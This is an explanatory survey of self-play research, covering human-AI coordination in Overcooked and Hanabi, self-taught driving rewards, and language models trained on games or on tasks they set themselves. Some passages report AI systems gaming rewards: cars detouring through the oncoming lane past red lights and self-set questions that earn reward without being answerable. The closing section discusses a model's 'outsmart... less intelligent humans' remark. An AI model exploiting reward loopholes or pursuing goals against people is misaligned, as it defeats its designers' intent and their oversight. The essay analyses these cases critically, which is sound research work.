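*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why unfamiliar partners matter more in cooperation than in competition. In each game, a program picks a branch and a person then picks the outcome. In the zero-sum version, the program takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, both sides receive the same reward, so the program takes the branch that leads to 8 if the person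 replies correctly. When the person makes a mistake there, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

To test this on a larger scale, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a round lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as one where the cooks keep bumping into each other and another where neither can finish a soup alone.

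The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population. To train a third kind, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players in half of the recordings. They then froze that network and trained an agent to score well with it as a partner. A second network, trained to imitate the players in the other half, served as the test partner.

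Self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves. With the test partner, they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play, while agents trained with an imitated person did far better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, their advantage over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits during the round and worked around them, which the imitation could not do.

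Some of those habits caused problems only when the agent played with a person instead of a copy of itself. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually allowed for traffic in only one direction and kept colliding with people coming the other way until they moved.

But some of the failures have nothing to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes one in the smallest kitchen, where either cook can do every job. If a person leaves plates on several counters, the 2019 agents stop making progress. They stand in corners or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even those trained with a model imitating a person. The two cooks have almost nothing to agree on there, so it is more likely that the agents had seldom seen plates in those places. Carroll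 and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results, that training with an imitated person simply exposes the learner to more situations than training with a copy of itself. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training had not helped. The stalled agents make it more plausible as at least part of the explanation.

### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is harder on partners because they have to communicate through the game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build each colour from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that good players therefore often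 rely on unspoken conventions to convey more with each hint.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself. But two agents trained separately this way will match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

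Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-play instead looks for

max_π E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a relabelling, drawn at random, that leaves the game unchanged. Among the levers, φ shuffles the nine that pay 1. A preference for one of them now matches the partner's only a ninth of the time, whereas the 0.9 lever stays where it is. In Hanabi the researchers shuffled the colours separately for each player in each training game. An agreement such as "blue means play your newest card" then stops working during training, and the learner has to find something else.

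Hu and colleagues also tried training the network on an extra task, predicting whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random start and the network's design.

| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
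| Self-play with the extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the extra exercise | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you compare only the first column of scores. In one pair of self-play agents, one agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to signal "discard your first card", but its partner treated the hint as "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with a leading self-play bot. Although the sample was small, the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to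 people.

Researchers using other-play must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and the method removes only the conventions that those relabellings disrupt. One of its Hanabi agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled. Other-play also cannot learn a local custom, such as people in a given country keeping right. With the two drivers on the narrow road, it would swap left and right for the partner half the time, so every strategy would average −4.5. If a driver could also pull over for a guaranteed score of 0, other-play would choose that.

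### More kinds of partner

An agent can also be trained with a pool of partners that learned separately, rather than with relabelled copies of itself, in the hope that some of the partners resemble people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found a gap in such pools by adding tomatoes to a cooking game. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained for points cooks onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. The pool covered many ways to score well, but it included no partner that would accept a lower score for the sake of a preference, as a person reasonably might.

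*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to have clashing conventions, then trained an agent to play with all of them. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average that people scored with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Ordinary self-play had found a convention that suited only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

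Training agents in varied kitchens may matter as much as training them with varied partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained to work in any layout might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both partners and kitchens. In 100 kitchens that no agent had trained in, agents from the five single-kitchen methods failed, while those trained with the combined method beat those trained by varying only the kitchens. In a trial with 73 people in two of the original layouts, agents trained with the combined method also coordinated better than their rivals. These results are encouraging, but variety alone does not guarantee good coordination. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, and those agents still could not play well with agents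 from other training runs.

### Diplomacy and the human anchor

A third approach takes the missing conventions directly from people. Researchers developed it for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A power seldom gets far without a rival's support, and the game has many equilibria. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, list Diplomacy and Hanabi among the games where self-play agents developed conventions that worked with each other but poorly with people.

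The remedy was a human anchor, a policy that imitates recorded human games. During both learning and look-ahead search, the researchers penalised the agent for moving away from it. Where two orders are worth the same, the reward leaves the choice open and the penalty settles it in favour of the one people usually give. Where one order is worth much more, the reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent can still play better than the people it imitates. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the anchored agents coordinated more effectively with human partners. Two versions of Meta's Diplodocus, one of these agents, played a 200-game tournament with 62 people and had higher average scores than everyone who played more than two games. (Diplodocus played without negotiation. Meta's Cicero, which negotiates in writing, raises the further question of honesty.)

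### Gigaflow's nine reward terms

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, have their own goals but depend on what others do. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple reported that self-play produced natural-looking driving without any recorded human driving in training. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and a single network of six million parameters controlled all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users travelled 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of experience. This cost around $8,000, based on the paper's estimate of $5 per million kilometres.

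The same network, with no further training, beat the best specialised programs on three public tests. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax, each out of 100. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers watched all the collisions and judged that the network could have avoided five.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their tests on nuPlan and Waymax as driving among human drivers, which overstates how human the traffic was. The scenes come from recordings of real traffic, but once a test begins, a simple formula sets the other cars' speeds. The most quoted result, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a simulation in which the same network, set to drive cautiously, also drove every other car. Gigaflow averaged 3 million kilometres per incident, against one police-reported crash per 829,000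 kilometres for American drivers, but the figures are not directly comparable because Gigaflow shared the road only with copies of itself.

A separate test measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings of human driving. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded driving, 0.66 for the best imitation program and 0.50 for cars that never move. It did well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but its speeds were less like people's than those of most imitation programs.

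The reward had nine terms. Three defined the task, which was to reach the waypoints without hitting anything or leaving the road. Four more covered how to drive, penalising harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing the line at a red light, and rewarding a car for following its lane's direction and keeping near the middle. The last two, a small reward for moving forward and a small penalty for time spent moving, mainly helped with training. The researchers drew most of the weights at random for each car, so that some drove carefully, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Each network received only its own car's weights. Up to 5% of cars also sometimes failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked for no reason.

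Much of the resulting behaviour was unplanned in the sense that nobody specified it. Cars took turns merging, although the reward had no term for merging. They also circled the block when traffic made a three-point turn impossible, and briefly entered the oncoming lane to get away from a car speeding up behind them. In a test where several lanes narrow to one, only the cars in the right-hand lanes got through after a billion training steps, but all the cars did after a hundred billion.

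The researchers built some customs of the road into the training. Cars kept to the correct side because the map gave every lane a direction and the reward included a penalty for going the wrong way, so one network could drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. The researchers also limited red lights in training to ten seconds, because a learner that weights early rewards more heavily than late ones has an incentive to jump a long red light.

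Gigaflow almost never ran stop signs in the CARLA tests, but this behaviour is harder to classify because the paper describes the reward inconsistently. The main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, while the formal definition of the reward mentions only red lights. Stopping at the signs was unplanned if the formal definition is correct, but intended if the main text is.

### Signs and lights in Tartu

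A group in Estonia that wants to put a self-taught driver on the streets of Tartu has studied such behaviour much more closely. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adapted Gigaflow's approach to a detailed map of the city. Their better-studied network had 57 years of experience and about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow. It scored 17 to 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99, so some of its faults may disappear with more training. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and 110 red-light violations.

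| Violation | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 62% | The car drove on, with nobody to yield to |
| Stop sign | 24% | The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign |
| Stop sign | 14% | The car did not stop and created danger |
| Red light | about 84% | The car had already crossed the line when the light turned red |
| Red light | about 16% | The car went around the line through the oncoming lane |

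Most of these violations came from differences between the designers' rules and CARLA's. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the designers chose not to penalise driving past either. CARLA therefore penalises cars for driving through empty junctions without slowing, even though the designers intended this behaviour. Their reward also penalised a car only for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction.

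The detour through the oncoming lane comes from a fault in the reward. The penalised line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can cross into the opposite lane and pass the light without penalty. Real cars could do this too, whereas box surfing in hide-and-seek depended on an error in the simulated physics. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. They also find it puzzling that Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since as far as they can tell it modelled them in much the same way.

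Their test of yielding shows most clearly what self-play leaves undetermined. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would crash if both kept their speed. None crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the line from the network, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases. The cars had evidently learned to avoid each other from positions and speeds, with priority playing little or no part. That works when both drivers are copies of the same network, but human drivers on either road would expect the car on the main road to go first.

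Apart from the penalty for collisions, nothing in the reward concerned giving way to pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When someone was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, though a pedestrian might not.

Cars that started in the wrong lane for a turn moved to the correct one in 127 of 128 trials, although for left turns they changed lanes only in the last one to three seconds.

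### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's. In their method, spiced self-play, a car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Everything else about how to drive comes from a human anchor, and they asked how much human driving the anchor needs.

The first step is to train a network τ to predict what a human driver did in recordings from Waymo's cars. Each recording lasts nine seconds, so 200 of them make half an hour. The researchers then freeze τ and train the driving policy π by self-play, for 20 billion steps, while minimising

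L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E_o[ D_KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o) ) ].

L_PPO is the usual loss for learning from reward, o is what the car observes, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and λ, set to 0.075, is the strength of the anchor. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ_a τ(a) log( τ(a)/π(a) ).

Suppose that at some junction the anchor waits with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. One that goes 99% of the time has a divergence of about 3.2, because it rarely makes a choice that people often make. A large enough reward for going can still outweigh this penalty. Training applies the penalty in the situations the policy reaches, including ones that never appear in the recordings.

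To test the result, the researchers put one trained car into 10,000 new scenes and replayed the recorded movements of everyone else.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
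| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the cars to 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. An imitation program trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The anchored cars' remaining collisions were also milder, and the share severe enough to carry a substantially higher risk of serious injury fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the anchored cars left the road about twice as often, so the share of trouble-free drives hardly changed with half an hour of data. The anchor mostly changed how the cars failed, though hitting the edge of an empty road is usually less harmful than hitting someone.

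The anchored cars also took longer to reach their destinations, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for cars without an anchor. They kept larger gaps and waited at junctions. The reward for arriving shrinks slightly with every step of delay, so the cars without an anchor rushed.

Replayed drivers do not react to the cars around them. They will drive into the back of a car that slows down, so Cornelisse and colleagues separate out the collisions that the trained car caused. They also do not brake when a car cuts in or take a gap that it leaves. Real drivers do both, and the people in the *Overcooked* trial adapted to their partners enough to narrow the differences between agents. A policy can also learn the replays themselves. Cars trained directly among replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes, better than any anchored car, but did worse when they met copies of themselves.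 In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

The network's inputs cover the car itself, nearby road users and the shape of the road, but not traffic lights or signs, so the test can't show whether an anchor would fix the faults found in Tartu. The anchor used half an hour of human driving, but the starting positions and destinations for self-play came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, so the training drew on more human driving data than that half hour.

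### A larger anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a much larger anchor, a traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings with access to the whole scene at once. It added a bonus, log π_ref(a|s), for each action a to which the reference model π_ref gave a high probability in scene s, and a KL penalty, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the two policies in the reverse order from Cornelisse's formula. At the junction described above, a policy that never waits would face an infinite penalty under Cornelisse's formula but one of only about 1.6 under Chang's. Chang's penalty becomes infinite when the policy does something to which the reference model gives zero probability.

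On a later version of the realism test, SPACeR scored 0.741, against 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation program, which ran about ten times more slowly. Nearly all of SPACeR's improvement came from the penalty. Adding only the penalty to the task reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding only the bonus lowered it slightly, to 0.69. With the penalty in place, the researchers could even drop the reward for reaching the destination.

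Chang and colleagues also tried a small anchor limited to the car's own view, as in spiced self-play, and it raised realism by 0.006. Cornelisse and colleagues gained 0.045, from 0.680 to 0.725, with half an hour of data. One obvious possible reason for the gap is the amount of self-play, which was 20 times larger in the later study, though the set-ups also differ in many other ways. Both groups found that the anchor need not perform well by itself. A reference model that scored 0.636 alone still produced a SPACeR policy that scored 0.732, and the half-hour anchor alone completed only 37% of its scenes without incident.

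The realism test has its own faults. In one case shown by Chang and colleagues, the trained car lost points for driving straight on, which was legal, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to leave the road, programs that repeat the error score better.

### What each remedy costs

Designers can add reward terms for exactly the behaviour they want, provided they can define it. Sisask and colleagues could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded at a line, although people recognise yielding without much trouble. Every term also has limits on where it applies, such as the end of the penalised line in Tartu, and agents trained by self-play are good at finding them. Gigaflow's low rate of violations suggests that enough terms and enough training can produce orderly driving, but whoever writes the terms must already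 know the customs of driving.

Training agents with varied partners saves designers from having to describe good behaviour, but it requires more training and some thought about what to vary. In the Tartu simulation, 49% of collisions involved a car that gave very little weight to avoiding them, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The careful cars evidently got practice with reckless ones. But the drivers differed only in the weights they gave to the same list of factors, which did not include right of way. Similarly, a pool of partners in a cooking game gives an agent no practice with tomato cooks if it doesn't include any.

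Human data can supply customs that nobody has managed to define. But someone has to collect it, and it describes only the people recorded, so drivers in Tartu may need a different half-hour of recordings from drivers in Phoenix. *TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play driving project, objects that SPACeR needs a separate reference model, and that an earlier anchored method ties the policy to recorded behaviour when self-play might find something better. The second objection is weaker when the anchor is only a penalty, since the reward can outweigh it. Even so, the penalty discourages departures from bad human habits as well as good ones, and the designers still have to decide how strong to make it.

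## Language models trained on games and what carries over to other tasks

The anchored self-play drivers learned human customs from half an hour of recordings. A language model starts with far more human data. Before it plays any game, it has learned to predict vast amounts of text, including poker advice and worked algebra solutions. Several research groups have therefore used self-play to test whether practice at simple games improves a model's mathematics, science and logic. Agents trained on hide-and-seek had no advantage at building a shelter in a new task, but they had started from random settings and had only the game to learn from.

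### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text-based two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker, and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade goods such as wood and gold. One model plays both sides. On each turn it receives the state of the game and is told which player it is, then writes out some reasoning and puts its move in a box at the end. An ordinary program reads the move, updates the game and passes the turn to the other player. The reward is given only at the end of the game, and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

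Training then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

E[ Σ_p Σ_{t∈T_p} (R_p − b_{G,p}) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | s_t, p, G) ].

Here G is the game, p is the seat, T_p is the set of turns that seat played, and R_p is its result. On turn t, s_t is the text the model was given and y_t is everything it wrote in reply. The gradient points in the direction that makes y_t more likely. A win therefore makes everything the winner wrote more likely, including any poor reasoning, and a loss makes everything the loser wrote less likely.

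The baseline b_{G,p} is a running average of one seat's past results in one game, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. If the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 70% of games and loses the rest, the first seat averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A baseline shared by both seats would stay near 0, because the two results always add up to zero, and every win would count the same. With separate baselines, a win counts for 0.6 from the first seat and 1.4 from the second, where winning is harder. Kuhn poker needs a similar correction because its first player loses slightly on average even with perfect play. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise from any one batch of games without changing the average direction of the update.

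Without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, with some containing just the word "bet" in a box, and its benchmark scores fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates. The reward did not prevent the change because it depended on the moves, not the reasoning.

### Ten points from three small games

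Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model. (Models labelled "Base" have learned only to continue text, while "Instruct" models have also learned to follow requests.)

| Model | Before training | After imitating game records | After self-play |
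|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

Self-play produced a higher average than imitation for every model, though for Llama the margin was under a point and imitation did better on two of the eight benchmarks. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone raised its average to 43.4, nine tenths of the full gain. A complete strategy for Kuhn poker consists of a handful of probabilities, so the model can hardly have learned facts there that help with algebra, and anything that carried over was a way of approaching problems.

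To find out what carried over, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is reasonable, since few maths problems call for it. These figures are consistent with habits carrying over from games to maths, but they don't show that the games caused the habits seen in the maths solutions. A model that improved through some other training might also divide problems into cases more often.

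Part of the improvement may also come from learning to give answers in the required form. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. A player choosing moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. A model that does worse than chance is probably often failing to give a legal move in the required form, and the same problem would lower its score on a maths test. Across six games, the standard Instruct version of the model averaged 57.6%, close to the 59.5% of the version trained by self-play.

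Liu and colleagues considered a related possibility, that almost any reward might strengthen useful habits a model already has. In their tests, training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play. So rewards from a game are not enough by themselves, and the choice of opponent matters. But the outcome of a game against a random opponent still depends on how well the model plays, so this did not test random rewards. A cleaner control would keep the self-play and decide the winner by coin toss.

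### How much of the gain belongs to self-play

A later study, *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to divide the gain into parts. The researchers had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games on templates taken from SPIRAL's three games, with fixed code to handle rewards and hidden information. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different results. Variations in rules, board size and notation brought the collection to 336 games.

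The training had two stages. The model first imitated examples of reasoning from a teacher, again Qwen3-32B, that played the games against itself. The model then played against a copy of itself and learned from the results. The first stage is imitation, even though its examples came from self-play, because the teacher did not learn from its games.

In the second stage, the model meets each variant only a few times, too few for a useful running average. Li and colleagues therefore used the baseline

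b = (K·ȳ + κ·m) / (K + κ),

where ȳ is the average of K other results from the same game and seat in the current batch, m is a prediction based on results from all the games, and κ sets how many results the prediction is worth. They set κ to 4 and normally had at least four other results. If those four averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's current position is.

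The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. All the imitation rows use the same teacher and the same amount of text.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| Imitation: game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| Imitation: problems that are not games | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
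| Imitation: SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Imitation: GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |
| GameSmith imitation, then self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| GameSmith imitation, then self-play with GameSmith's baseline | 64.9 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total, 17.0 from imitating a teacher and 2.4, or about an eighth, from self-play. With SPIRAL's baselines, self-play would have added only 0.2 points. Most of the benefit of imitation also has little to do with games, because imitating the same teacher's work on other problems added 15.3 points, 1.7 fewer than imitating its work on games.

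How much each stage adds depends partly on their order. Self-play came second, after imitation had already made the easier improvements. In SPIRAL, which had no earlier stage, self-play added 10.5 points to the same model, though on a different set of benchmarks. Imitation and self-play probably teach the model much the same things, and whichever comes first produces most of the improvement.

The comparison also understates the value of games, which need no answer key. The non-game problems came from eight datasets with answer keys, and the researchers kept only the solutions that matched the keys. Competition mathematics made up 43% of the non-game data, but Qwen3-4B-Base still scored higher in maths when trained on the games, 45.7 against 40.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic needed to score many of the new games helps.

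### Better reasoning or just more of it?

Models trained on the teacher's moves without its reasoning kept the answer format, but all their scores fell drastically, so learning the format is not enough. However, this control also trained the models to answer without working anything out, which would itself lower scores on a maths test. It does not show whether the other models learned to reason better or only to write out, at length, reasoning they could already do. The speed of learning favours the second explanation, since about 1,000 examples raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 62.3 and several thousand more made almost no difference.

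Results outside the Qwen family are mixed. GLM-4-9B learned more from games than from other problems, but Mistral-Nemo did not. The other problems raised Mistral-Nemo's score by 10.6 points, so it had plenty of room to improve and could evidently learn from a Qwen teacher. It gained less than half as much from the games, and SPIRAL's three games left it slightly worse than before. In SPIRAL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, while OctoThinker, which was built from Llama with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8.0. A model's earlier training thus seems to matter more than its family, which again suggests that games mainly draw out abilities the model gained from that training.

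### What stays behind in the game

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some of what a model learns from games fails to carry over to other tasks. A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. Both methods earn the same reward, but only the second is useful elsewhere. The paper calls this obstacle domain specificity. Another obstacle, which it calls contextual stasis, is that a game's rules and setting never change during play, whereas each intermediate result in a long maths problem changes what remains to be solved.

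They also reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base using its published code. The average gain across SPIRAL's eight benchmarks was about 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of it came from one benchmark. The score did not change on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC 2023. The rerun used two GPUs instead of the original eight, so it may have involved less training. Even so, the result suggests that the ten-point gain can vary considerably.

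Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning. If A is the usual result minus its baseline, training uses

A·φ + 0.2·ψ

in its place. The grade φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for reasoning that would work anywhere, and ψ runs from −1 to +1 according to whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. A win with an A of 0.6 counts for 0.8 if both grades are perfect, and for nothing if both are 0. This brought the average gain on the eight benchmarks to about 10.3 points.

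Five annotators rated the abstractness of each model's reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. The untrained model averaged 2.48, the SPIRAL model 3.24 and the Stratagem model 4.06. Training on winning alone apparently encourages some general reasoning, and grading the reasoning as well encourages more. The benchmark evidence for the two obstacles is weaker. Without ψ, the model solved two fewer problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three fewer out of 40 on AMC 2023, and Feng and colleagues did not report removing φ alone. The extra improvement also doesn't come purely from winning, because the reward now includes GPT-4's assessment of the reasoning, much as KataGo's reward includes its author's preference for keeping points.

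### Problems that a model sets itself

A model can also invent its own exercises, so nobody has to supply games. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Python runs the program to establish the right answer, and the system discards programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

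The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 − r, where r is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that it gets 0 when r is 0 or 1. A puzzle that the solver solves once in eight attempts therefore gives the proposer 0.875. This favours puzzles that the solver rarely solves over puzzles it solves about half the time.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score in mathematics and coding rose from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver still raised the score to 45.4, so training the proposer added little. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that uses human-written problems.

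Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a challenger and a solver that started as copies of the same model. They had no program to check the answers, so they treated the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If a share p of its attempts agree on that answer, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

a formula that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out. Agreement of 50% earns the full 1 point, and agreement of 90% earns 0.2. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning.

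R-Zero's progress did not last. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) followed it through five rounds, used a newer model to judge 200 questions from each, and found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. A question with no right answer tends to divide the solver's attempts, so it earns a reward much like that of a useful hard question. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the attempts agree, and this filter raised the share of invalid questions further. Training on repaired versions of the questions gave an average score of 49.91 on seven maths benchmarks, against 46.54 for the originals. When a solver marks its own work by majority vote, its answers can be consistent but wrong, as with the square-counting program that Samuel worried about.

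In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on SPIRAL, had a model write whole interactive tasks as programs, each with a hint. The solver gets the reward that the task defines, while the designer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helps. In one task the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. Impossible tasks and tasks that are already easy earn nothing from this measure because the hint doesn't help. A guessing game with the answer in the hint would score well, but the designer's instructions forbid giving the answer away. The other 60% of the designer's reward depends on how close the solver's win rate is to the range from 40% to 60%.

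This method raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. A fixed set of tasks written by the stronger GPT-5.5 raised it only to 53.0, which suggests that tasks adapted to the learner are more useful, though the fixed set also differed in other ways. Scores rose by 14 to 18 points on three of the four sets of procedurally generated puzzles, which most resembled the training tasks, and by about one point on competition mathematics.

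The designer also needed documents from the web and textbooks, which Liu and colleagues gave it to build tasks on. Without them, it once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. When they kept the documents but removed both the designer's training and its memory of earlier tasks, the solver finished 9.7 points below its starting score.

### An alarming sentence

During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and warned that systems that set their own tasks still need human oversight.

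The context makes the sentence less sinister. It apparently comes from the model's reasoning about what puzzle to propose, just after it had planned a ludicrously convoluted function that other models would struggle to work out. The proposer's instructions asked for a difficult puzzle to serve as an I.Q. test, and its reward rose as the solver failed more often. The model had more or less been asked to outsmart others, so the sentence is weak evidence that training had given it a hostile goal.

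Apart from some rules about format, the reward did not depend on what the model wrote before producing a puzzle or an answer. Other models in the same study included a Chinese phrase in an English explanation or wrote step-by-step plans in their code comments, also without being asked to.

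## Bluffing and deception learned under competition

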